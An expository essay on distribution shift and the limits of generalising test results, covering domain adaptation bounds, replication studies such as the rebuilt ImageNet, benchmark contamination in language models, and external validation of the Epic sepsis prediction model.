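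Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results of this weaker kind for endless sequences of 0s and 1s. Suppose a predictor succeeds on a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. From then on its guesses generate the rest of the sequence, so every success corresponds to some finite opening string. The finite strings are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the infinite sequences are not, so every predictor fails on all but countably many of them. This doesn't show that failure is likely, because the sequences that occur in practice might all be among the successes, but mathematics alone cannot establish that they are.

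### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a *model*, meaning here a set of hypotheses that the user is prepared to consider. They propose asking only that such an algorithm do as well as possible relative to the model. This is a reasonable demand, and learning theory can often prove that the algorithm meets it.

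The oatmeal example shows that the same data can support different conclusions under different models. All six kinds of bowl tried were bad, and the two hot, bright kinds remain untried. The bad bowls included hot and cold ones, bright and dull ones, and reeking and odorless ones, so if tastiness depends on at most one of these three features, none of them matters and the untried kinds must be bad too. If we assume only that smell doesn't matter, the two untried kinds must be alike, but they could both be good.

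In Bayesian learning, the user supplies a prior, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability. Anyone who believes those probabilities must also expect the Bayesian method to have the lowest error. Most practitioners choose the prior partly for convenience and assume only that one of the hypotheses is true. They still get a guarantee, because under weak conditions there are priors for which the expected error approaches that of someone who knew the true hypothesis.

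Learning theory addresses whether a method makes good use of an assumption, not whether the assumption is true. For example, a proof establishes that reweighting works under its two conditions, but it takes observation to find out whether a particular hospital meets them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on Sober's quantifier-shift argument and, like him, concede that local assumptions still need support. Their proposal is enough to defend cross-validation against its opposite, but someone still has to check whether the hospital meets the conditions for reweighting.

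### A bound on target error

One such guarantee is about shift in particular. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered classifiers trained in one setting and applied in another where correct answers are scarce or missing. The bound, as Zhao states it, is for rules that sort inputs into two classes. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of rules under consideration, and let $\epsilon_P(h)$ and $\epsilon_Q(h)$ be the error rates of rule $h$ under test and target conditions. Then for every rule in $\mathcal{H}$,

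$$\epsilon_Q(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_P(h) + D + \lambda^*$$

The first term is the test error. The second is a distance between the two input distributions:

$$D = \max_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \bigl|\,P[h \neq h'] - Q[h \neq h']\,\bigr|$$

Two rules may disagree at one rate on test inputs and at another on target inputs. $D$ is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair of rules. (Zhao writes it as half of the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ divergence, and with infinitely many rules the maximum becomes a least upper bound.) Whether two rules disagree doesn't depend on the correct answer, so ungraded target inputs are enough to estimate $D$.

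The third term is the smallest total error that any single rule achieves across both settings:

$$\lambda^* = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \bigl(\epsilon_P(h) + \epsilon_Q(h)\bigr)$$

It is large when no rule in the set fits both. Because it includes the error on the target, nobody can estimate it without correct answers from the target.

The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves the minimum. If $h$ is wrong about a target case, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so

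$$\epsilon_Q(h) \le \epsilon_Q(h^*) + Q[h \neq h^*]$$

The two rules' disagreement on target inputs exceeds their disagreement on test inputs by at most $D$, by the definition of $D$. On test inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $P[h \neq h^*] \le \epsilon_P(h) + \epsilon_P(h^*)$. Substituting gives the bound, since the errors of $h^*$ on test and target inputs add up to $\lambda^*$.

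Consider a spam filter that flags every message containing a link. In the test, 10% of messages contain a link, and 90% of those are spam, as are 5% of the rest. The filter's test error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%. At the company that wants to use it, 40% of messages contain a link. Let $\mathcal{H}$ contain the four rules that look only at whether there is a link. The largest gap comes from two rules that disagree only on messages with links, which gives $D$ = 40% − 10% = 30 points. Now suppose that links at the company are either just as suspicious as in the test, or mostly harmless because staff use them to share documents, so that only 10% of messages with links are spam:

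| At the company | Test error | $D$ | $\lambda^*$ | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links are as suspicious as in the test | 5.5% | 30% | 12.5% | 48% | 7% |
| Links are mostly harmless | 5.5% | 30% | 20.5% | 56% | 39% |

The bound holds in both rows, but in the first it is nearly seven times the actual error. Anyone who dropped the last term in the second row would report a worst case of 35.5%, the sum of test error and distance, when the filter's actual error is 39%. The company cannot tell from the test or its unlabeled messages which row is correct.

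Assuming covariate shift does not remove the need for $\lambda^*$. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports theorems showing that, under covariate shift, the target error can exceed one half with high probability if only $D$ or only $\lambda^*$ is small. To see why a small $D$ is not enough, suppose the inputs are whole numbers, with many even numbers in the test and the odd numbers between them in the target. Every even number is spam and no odd number is. This relation is the same in both sets, so the shift is a covariate shift. If the available rules can only cut the number line at one point, they can hardly separate the two sets, so $D$ is close to zero. But the rule "everything is spam" is always right in the test and always wrong in the target.

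Developers can also try to lower the bound by training a model to ignore whatever distinguishes test inputs from target inputs, which makes $D$ smaller. Zhao warns that this may increase $\lambda^*$ if the discarded information was relevant to the answer. In the spam example, making the filter ignore links lowers $D$ to 0, since the filter can then only flag everything or nothing. $D$ falls by the same amount whether links at the company are as suspicious as in the test or mostly harmless. In the first case, $\lambda^*$ rises from 12.5% to 52.5%, and the best remaining rule (flag nothing) has an error of 39% at the company. In the second, the same rule has an error of only 7%.

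### Identical inputs and opposite answers

A better method cannot remove this limit. Suppose a method is given graded test cases and ungraded target inputs, and must produce a rule $f$ for the target. Let $A$ be a set of inputs that makes up a share $q$ of target cases. Consider two targets with the same inputs, whose correct answers agree outside $A$ and are opposite everywhere in $A$.

The method receives the same information in both cases, so it produces the same rule $f$. For each input in $A$, that rule is wrong in exactly one of the two targets. Therefore

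$$\epsilon_1(f) + \epsilon_2(f) \ge q$$

and the error in at least one target is $q/2$ or more. If the method uses random choices, the same holds for its expected error. More data of the same kind would not help, because the two targets would still produce identical data.

How bad this is depends on what the evaluator assumes. If the relation between inputs and answers may change anywhere, $A$ can contain every input, and no method is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. Under covariate shift, the test constrains the answers on the inputs it covers, so $A$ can contain only inputs that never occur in the test. Zhao proves the result for covariate shift.

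The same argument limits any estimate of a fixed model's accuracy. If the model is right about everything in $A$ in one target and therefore wrong about all of it in the other, its two accuracies differ by $q$, and any single estimate is off by at least $q/2$ in one of them. In the hospital example, one case in ten came with a photograph and the test had none, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.6% to 76.6%. The midpoint, 71.6%, has the smallest worst-case error, but it could still be off by up to five points.

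The proof no longer applies once the method has some answers from the target. Grading even 20 of the company's messages with links would almost certainly show whether 90% or 10% of them are spam. Without such answers, the evaluator has to make an assumption that excludes one of the two targets. Zhao describes an approach called testable learning, in which a method either produces a rule with a guarantee or produces no rule because the target inputs look too different. This check is useful, but it uses only inputs, so it cannot detect that links have become harmless.

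### How much shift would overturn the claim?

An evaluator may be able to defend the claim that a shift is small even if they cannot defend the assumption that nothing has changed. A bound on the shift gives them a range instead of a single estimate. They can also find the smallest shift that would make a claim false.

Reweighting put the model's accuracy at the hospital at 74%, with hard cases making up 60% of the total. Suppose the hospital will use the model only if its accuracy is at least 70%. Let $\delta$ be the number of points by which the model does worse on the hospital's hard cases than on the test's, and assume that easy cases are unaffected. Then

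$$\text{accuracy at the hospital} = 74 - 0.6\,\delta$$

The claim becomes false when $\delta$ exceeds 4/0.6, or about 6.7 points. If the hospital needed only 60%, the limit would be about 23 points, and the claim would still hold after the 15-point drop in the earlier example. Two claims based on the same test can therefore need very different amounts of support.

A similar calculation applies to cases missing from the test. Suppose a share $e$ of the hospital's cases are of some new kind, and the model gets all of them wrong. Its accuracy is then $(1-e) \times 74\%$, which falls below 70% once $e$ exceeds about 5.4%. Because this calculation assumes the worst about the new cases, it requires no assumptions about what they are.

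These calculations don't show how large the shift is, and the impossibility argument implies that ungraded inputs can't either. But evidence too weak to estimate $\delta$ may be enough to show that it is below 6.7. Suppose five other hospitals have graded the same model's answers, and its accuracy on hard cases differed from the test's by at most three points at each. That is decent evidence that the claim is safe, provided the sixth hospital isn't unusual. If the differences had ranged up to twelve points, the sixth hospital should grade some of its own cases before relying on the claim.

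### Betting against exchangeability

Once a system is in use, an evaluator can watch for signs that conditions have changed. If test and deployed cases are exchangeable, their order carries no information, and nobody can expect to profit by betting on the next case at fair odds. In a sequential test, the evaluator starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each new case. A large profit is evidence against exchangeability.

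Suppose the evaluator ranks each new prompt by length among all the prompts so far, including 1,000 from the test. If the prompts are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking (after a random adjustment for ties), so it lands in the longer half with probability 1/2. Each time, the evaluator bets half of the current money that the new prompt will land in the longer half. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5, so the average factor is 1.

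By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ dollars is at most $\alpha$ under exchangeability. Reaching $20 at any point is therefore evidence against exchangeability at the 5% level. The evaluator can check the total after every case and stop at any time without weakening this guarantee, whereas repeating an ordinary significance test after every case would eventually produce a false alarm. If 13 of the first 16 deployed prompts land in the longer half, the starting dollar grows to $1.5^{13} \times 0.5^{3}$, or about $24.

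The test detects only changes that the bets are designed to exploit. Betting on length won't reveal that staff have started to leave out symptoms unless this also changes the length. Detecting a change in the relation between prompts and correct answers requires bets on graded results, so someone has to keep grading. An alarm doesn't show that the change matters, since longer prompts may be no harder than shorter ones. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of stability if the evaluator had little idea what to bet on.

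The procedure cannot justify the initial decision to deploy, because there are no deployed cases to bet on yet. It is also slow for the forecaster. With these stakes, the money passes $20 only after eight straight wins, which takes eight new models if each model is one round. The forecaster would also have to bet on deviations from the trend line, not on the raw scores.

### Does visible shift predict hidden shift?

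The calculation for the hospital needed a limit on $\delta$, and the evaluator may have no other hospitals to compare. However, the evaluator can usually measure how much the inputs changed. If the relation between inputs and outcomes tends to change more when the inputs change more, the evaluator could use the measured change to set the limit.

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, tested this idea on two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. The data cover 680 studies at 65 sites, examining 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites, the researchers treated one as the source and the other as the target. They used the source's full results, but from the target only participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They used these data to build 95% prediction intervals for the target's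 result, then checked how often the actual result fell inside.

Intervals that assumed no shift contained the target's result less than 95% of the time. Reweighting the source to match the target's participants did not fix this, and sometimes lowered coverage further because the reweighted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. These results are evidence against assuming covariate shift by default, since the laboratories were trying to follow identical procedures.

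The researchers then measured both kinds of shift on comparable scales. For $L$ uncorrelated characteristics $X_1, \dots, X_L$, the visible shift is

$$t_X = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\bigl(E_Q[X_l] - E_P[X_l]\bigr)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(X_l)}}$$

This is a typical difference between the sites' averages, in units of standard deviations. If average age differs by 0.3 standard deviations and average income by 0.1, $t_X$ is about 0.22. The hidden shift is

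$$t_{Y|X} = \frac{E_Q\bigl[\phi - \phi_P(X)\bigr]}{\mathrm{sd}_P\bigl(\phi - \phi_P(X)\bigr)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the outcome or, in an experiment comparing two groups, a version of the outcome whose average equals the treatment effect. The term $\phi_P(X)$ is the expected value of $\phi$ at the source for people with characteristics $X$. The numerator is therefore how far $\phi$ at the target departs, on average, from its expected value at the source for people with the same characteristics.

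In most comparisons, the hidden shift was smaller in magnitude than the visible one. The two tended to rise together, and pairs of one American and one foreign site generally showed larger shifts than pairs of American sites. The ratio $t_{Y|X}/t_X$ roughly followed a bell curve, and the researchers suggest a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.75 as one reasonable description. Under that distribution, the hidden shift would be smaller than the visible one about 82% of the time.

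Prediction intervals based on this pattern achieved valid coverage. Intervals based on the worst possible hidden shift of a given size did too, but only when the researchers used the data to set that size, which nobody could do in a real application. These worst-case intervals were also much wider. The pattern therefore allowed more precise predictions than a worst-case bound, without assuming that the hidden shift was zero.

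Jin and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Suppose many small accidents make each small group of people slightly more or less common at the target than at the source, independently of one another. Such accidents move all standardized averages by roughly comparable amounts, so how far the measured characteristics move indicates how strong the accidents were. In an experiment, the hidden shift tends to be smaller because part of the variation in outcomes comes from random treatment assignment, which the accidents do not affect.

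The explanation assumes that nobody deliberately chose how the sites differ, and the researchers limit their conclusions to settings like these replication projects. They exclude, for example, a case where one site deliberately recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people. When they used measures of shift that were not standardized or were numerically unstable, the pattern either disappeared or produced much wider intervals.

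Many differences between AI tests and deployments are deliberate. A test author picks questions that current models find difficult, a developer trains a model to do well on a known benchmark, and a user rewrites a harmful request until the filter lets it through. The rewritten requests may resemble harmless ones in every respect the evaluator measures, so a small visible shift would not be reassuring. Two hospitals that use the same model under the same procedures are more like the laboratories in the study, and the visible shift between them is a reasonable first guess at the size of the hidden one. Checking this guess would require graded results from many pairs of settings.

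## Image classifiers on re-collected test sets

Image classifiers assign a picture to a category such as "goldfish." Researchers have tested thousands of them in many pairs of settings, using both old and new pictures, so we can check whether performance carries over according to a general rule. The simplest rule, that accuracy stays the same, failed even when researchers tried to reproduce the original test, but a weaker rule did surprisingly well.

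### Rebuilding two benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. CIFAR-10 has small images in ten categories, and ImageNet has larger images in a thousand.

The team followed the original procedures as closely as it could. For CIFAR-10, it took 2,000 pictures from the same larger collection as the original, matched the keywords within each category, and had two graduate students label them. For ImageNet, it searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then viewed grids of 48 pictures and picked out the ones that belonged to a given category. The final set had 10,000 pictures.

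Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance cannot explain a drop this large, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point.

An obvious suspect was overfitting. Developers had tuned their models against the same test pictures for years, so the scores might have reflected those particular pictures. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most, since they had the most tuning behind them. In fact, the models with the highest scores tended to lose the least. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points, while an older type of method lost 12.5. The ranking barely changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracies well (in percent):

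$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might have cost every model about the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact.

They also sketch how such a line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty and each model has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve, then

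$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}) + v$$

The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. $u$ depends on how varied the difficulties are in each set, and $v$ on how much harder one set is on average. If the new pictures are harder but equally varied, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is negative. With $v = -0.5$, the three accuracies fall to 31%, 69% and 93%. The same increase in difficulty therefore lowers the accuracy of the model that started at 84% by 15 points, and that of the model that started at 97.7% by fewer than five.

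### How far the line extends

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether this pattern holds beyond rebuilt benchmarks. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to modern neural networks, and ran over 100,000 evaluations. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on the first, tested them on images from both that were not used in training, and plotted one accuracy against the other on the probit scale. The points often fell close to a straight line, a result they call "accuracy on the line."

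They measured closeness by $R^2$, the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models on one rebuilt version of CIFAR-10 and 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet. It was also high for some larger changes, including 0.984 for models trained on satellite images from 2002–2013 and tested on images from 2016–2018, even counting only the region where each model did worst. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

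Accuracy on the old test set predicted accuracy on the new one, even though the two often differed by ten points or more. The bound on target error could not offer this, because a bound of that type makes new accuracy predictable only if it guarantees that the new accuracy is close to the old.

However, the line depends on the kind of model. Models trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10 pictures, without any training on CIFAR-10, fell on a different line with a smaller drop. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, models first trained on ImageNet also formed their own line, with an $R^2$ of 0.881, compared with 0.536 for models trained only on the wildlife photographs.

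### Tracing the ImageNet drop

A line describes the drop without explaining it. One specific assumption behind the comparison was that the new ImageNet pictures were as easy to recognize as the old ones. Recht and colleagues had tried to ensure this using each picture's *selection frequency*, the share of workers who picked it as belonging to its category. They built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures to see how much it mattered:

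| How the team chose pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequency in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The main results come from the matched set, whose average was close to the original set's 71%, so the assumption seemed to have passed a check.

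*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed why that check was unreliable. The team had estimated each selection frequency from only about ten workers, so chance affected the estimates. Suppose workers select a clear picture 90% of the time and a doubtful one 50% of the time, and that 80% of the original ImageNet pictures are clear but only 20% of the Flickr pool. Among pictures selected by eight out of ten workers, about 95% of those from ImageNet would be clear, compared with 52% of those from Flickr, because the Flickr pool has many more doubtful pictures that could be selected that often by chance. Matching the observed frequencies therefore produces a harder test set. Averaging the same frequencies again can't reveal the problem, because they still contain the same chance errors.

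Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgments from 40 workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder to recognize. They then reweighted the new pictures to match the original set's selection frequencies, using a statistical model to account for the remaining noise. The average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5. The slope of the line fell from 1.13 to 1.01, as one would expect if unequal difficulty had caused most of its excess over 1.

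The figure depends on the method. Simple reweighting with the new judgments left a drop of 5.7 points, and a standard correction for bias left 4.6. In all three estimates, the selection of pictures accounts for more than half of the original drop. The researchers could not separate the possible causes of the remaining drop, such as overfitting and changes in how workers judged pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues found this error by checking a specific assumption, which required new evidence. The uniformity premise would not have led anyone to the error.

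### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found exceptions even among images. When they added random noise independently to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. In tumor detection from tissue images, models that were 95% accurate on images from the hospitals they were trained on ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. They could reduce this variation but did not fully explain it.

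The failures are easier to explain in tabular data, where each case is a row of recorded facts, such as a person's age, education and occupation. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings, on census and traffic data. It also estimated how much of the accuracy drop came from a change in the mix of inputs and how much came from concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

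| Task and shift | Accuracy drop | Share from concept shift | $R^2$ of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people (simulated) | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.841 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.749 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.379 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.371 |
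| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.191 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.038 |

The two shifts with little or no concept shift have the best lines. Among the other five, the line doesn't consistently get worse as the share of concept shift grows, so that share alone isn't enough to predict how badly the rule will fail.

Concept shift can break the line by changing which model is more accurate. Suppose two models predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and their predictions differ only for college graduates in management, who make up 20% of people in both California and Puerto Rico. In this group, 70% earn more than $50,000 in California, but only 30% do in Puerto Rico. Model A predicts "yes" for all of them, model B predicts "no," and both are correct for 85% of everyone else. In California, A is right 82% of the time and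 B 74%. In Puerto Rico, these figures are reversed. A does better in California because most college graduates in management there earn more than $50,000, and learning that rate more precisely would not help in Puerto Rico.

Liu and colleagues suggest that concept shift is common in tabular data because tables leave out relevant facts, such as local economic conditions. A picture usually contains most of what someone needs to label it, so the correct label seldom changes from one place to another. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of places or times with accuracy drops of more than eight points, and attributed most of the drop to concept shift in at least 80% of them. This does not show how common concept shift is overall, since they counted only pairs with large drops. But *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2025), an expanded version of the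 study, still found concept shift to be the most common kind of shift across eight datasets and 172 pairs.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models with higher accuracy under the original conditions had lower accuracy under new ones. On such datasets, someone who picked the model with the highest original accuracy would miss the one that does best under the new conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this inverse correlation.

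### Newer models and rebuilt language tests

Recent evidence from image classifiers supports a looser version of the rule. *CNS-Bench* (2025) altered pictures by gradually increasing amounts, in ways that should not affect their category, and found that classifiers' accuracy on the altered pictures was still correlated with their accuracy on the originals. But within one family of models, larger models were somewhat less accurate on the altered pictures than their original accuracy would predict.

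Comparisons between different types of model are less secure. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the ImageNet test pictures and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. With the new labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points for conventionally trained classifiers, but by 5 to 6 points for language models that accept images. Part of this increase comes from more lenient scoring, since a picture of several objects can now have several correct answers. Still, a language model that trailed a conventional classifier by three points under the old labels could lead under the new ones. Testing on the rebuilt ImageNet would not have exposed this problem, because it has similar structural faults at a similar rate, according to Volkov and colleagues.

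For language models, the main worry about old tests is contamination, where test questions leak into the training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of questions modeled on GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. On the new questions, some models lost up to 8% in accuracy, and several model families did consistently worse. The leading models at the time showed little or no loss.

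Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examined whether contamination changes rankings. They used existing answers from 47 public models on four benchmarks, including GSM8K, and compared the original questions with paraphrases and with newly written equivalents. The rank correlation between the original and paraphrased questions was 0.997, where 1 means identical rankings, and no model moved by more than three places. The correlation between the original and newly written questions was 0.972.

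The comparison could detect contamination. Xiao and Cheng added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and one of these fell 17 places in the GSM8K ranking when tested on paraphrased questions. They estimated that contamination would noticeably change the ranking only if it favored some models over others by about 16 points. For 95% of the public models' results, they estimated an advantage of at most 3.5 points.

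They also had a problem similar to the one with ImageNet. On one benchmark, even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases because the rewording had made the questions harder. Without those models for comparison, the drop would have looked like widespread memorization.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the 47 models range widely in ability and a strong model will usually beat a weak one on any sensible test. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats this kind of correlation as trivial, and removes the effect of original performance before comparing results on different new datasets. Even with a correlation of 0.997, some closely matched models can swap ranks, and a buyer may be choosing only between such models.

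Paraphrases and newly written equivalents also keep the type of question the same. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes training on leaked questions from overtraining on a type of task. A developer who trains a model heavily on school arithmetic will raise its score on GSM8K and on any faithful copy, so the copy cannot show whether the model reasons well about anything else.

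Xiao and Cheng's models date from about 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for the leading models of 2026. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) offers indirect evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It hid parts of multiple-choice questions and asked the models to guess the missing parts. They succeeded substantially less often on newly generated questions than on three existing benchmarks, which suggests memorization is still a concern. This result does not show whether the models' ranking would change.

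### What a measured line can justify

Accuracy on the line is itself an induction from the many pairs of datasets where it has held, so anyone who applies it to a new pair assumes that the new pair resembles them. This assumption is narrower than the uniformity premise, and the exceptions suggest checking whether the models are of similar types, whether the relation between inputs and correct answers is stable, and whether anyone chose the new cases to defeat the models. Miller and colleagues show that the line can disappear when cases are chosen that way.

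Even where a line exists, an evaluator needs to know its slope and height to predict accuracy. The three ImageNet test sets came from the same pool of pictures, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between them. If the hospital has already graded ten models on its own cases, and their accuracies form a line when plotted against their test scores, it can estimate an eleventh model's accuracy from that model's test score alone. This partly escapes the extrapolator's circle, because the hospital can reuse what it learned from grading the first ten models.

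A hospital with no graded cases might try to estimate the line from ungraded ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) predicts models' accuracy on new inputs from how often pairs of them agree on old and new inputs. But agreement is computed without the correct answers, so by the impossibility argument it cannot rule out that those answers have changed.

The hospital also has to ask whether its questions are more like pictures or census records. Liu and colleagues group language with pictures, because the text often contains most of what is needed to answer. That is plausible for an exam question, whose author includes the relevant facts. But hospital staff may leave out a symptom or a medication, and if they do so more often in one department than in another, the same words can have different correct answers. A line measured on exam questions would then be weak evidence about the hospital, even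 if it had fit every previous exam.

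## Medical systems in hospitals and in the hands of patients

Hospital records leave out facts that affect the outcome, and they reflect what staff did as well as the patient's condition. A sepsis prediction tool used in American hospitals showed how much this matters when it did much worse in independent tests than its developer had reported. In a later experiment, members of the public used language models that could answer medical questions well without human involvement, but most participants still got the answers wrong.

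### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, built a model that uses each patient's record to update a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version.

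Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give 0.5. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, that range was a 95% confidence interval from three sites, and Epic gave no single best estimate.

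Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. About 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the cases in which an alert could have helped most. These made up 7% of all sepsis cases.

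### Which assumptions failed?

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

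The timing matters because the model uses antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score can rise in response, and the model then appears to have predicted something the doctor already knew. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. They kept the patients, the model and the definition of sepsis the same, and changed only which predictions they counted:

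| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Before those orders, the model predicted sepsis no better than chance. The model's use of the orders explains only part of this last drop in performance, because the model also had less information earlier in the stay. The score of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

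Changing which predictions were counted changed the AUROC by more than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The gap could therefore have arisen without a difference in patients, although these results do not show how much of it came from timing.

Changing the definition of sepsis is a form of concept shift, and it also affects the model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the model's second version on 198,494 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and compared the same scores with three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under the CDC's definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the most common definition in research), and 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure.

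A model's measured performance also depends on the patient mix, including the mix of patients who do not have sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Many of these patients are presumably easy to tell apart from sepsis cases, and including them makes a model look better. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The higher figure would mislead a hospital that wants alerts for its wards.

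### Marking what differs between two hospitals

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed a method for working out what has to be measured again to apply a result to a new setting. They call a result *transportable* if it can be calculated for the new setting from the original experiment and observations of the new setting, without repeating the experiment there.

The method starts with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The researcher then adds a marker to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes these markers as unobserved factors that could produce the differences. A researcher who leaves a variable unmarked is claiming that it responds to its causes the same way in both settings.

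A set of rules called the do-calculus then determines whether the markers can be confined to quantities that someone can observe in the new setting. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) reports that, for causal effects, this is possible exactly when the result is transportable. In the simplest case, two populations differ only in how old people are. If $do(x)$ means giving everyone treatment $x$, $z$ is age, and an asterisk denotes the new population, the transport formula is

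$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The first factor comes from the original experiment, and the second requires only a count of ages in the new population. This is the reweighting identity applied to an experiment. Other diagrams lead to other formulas or show that no formula exists.

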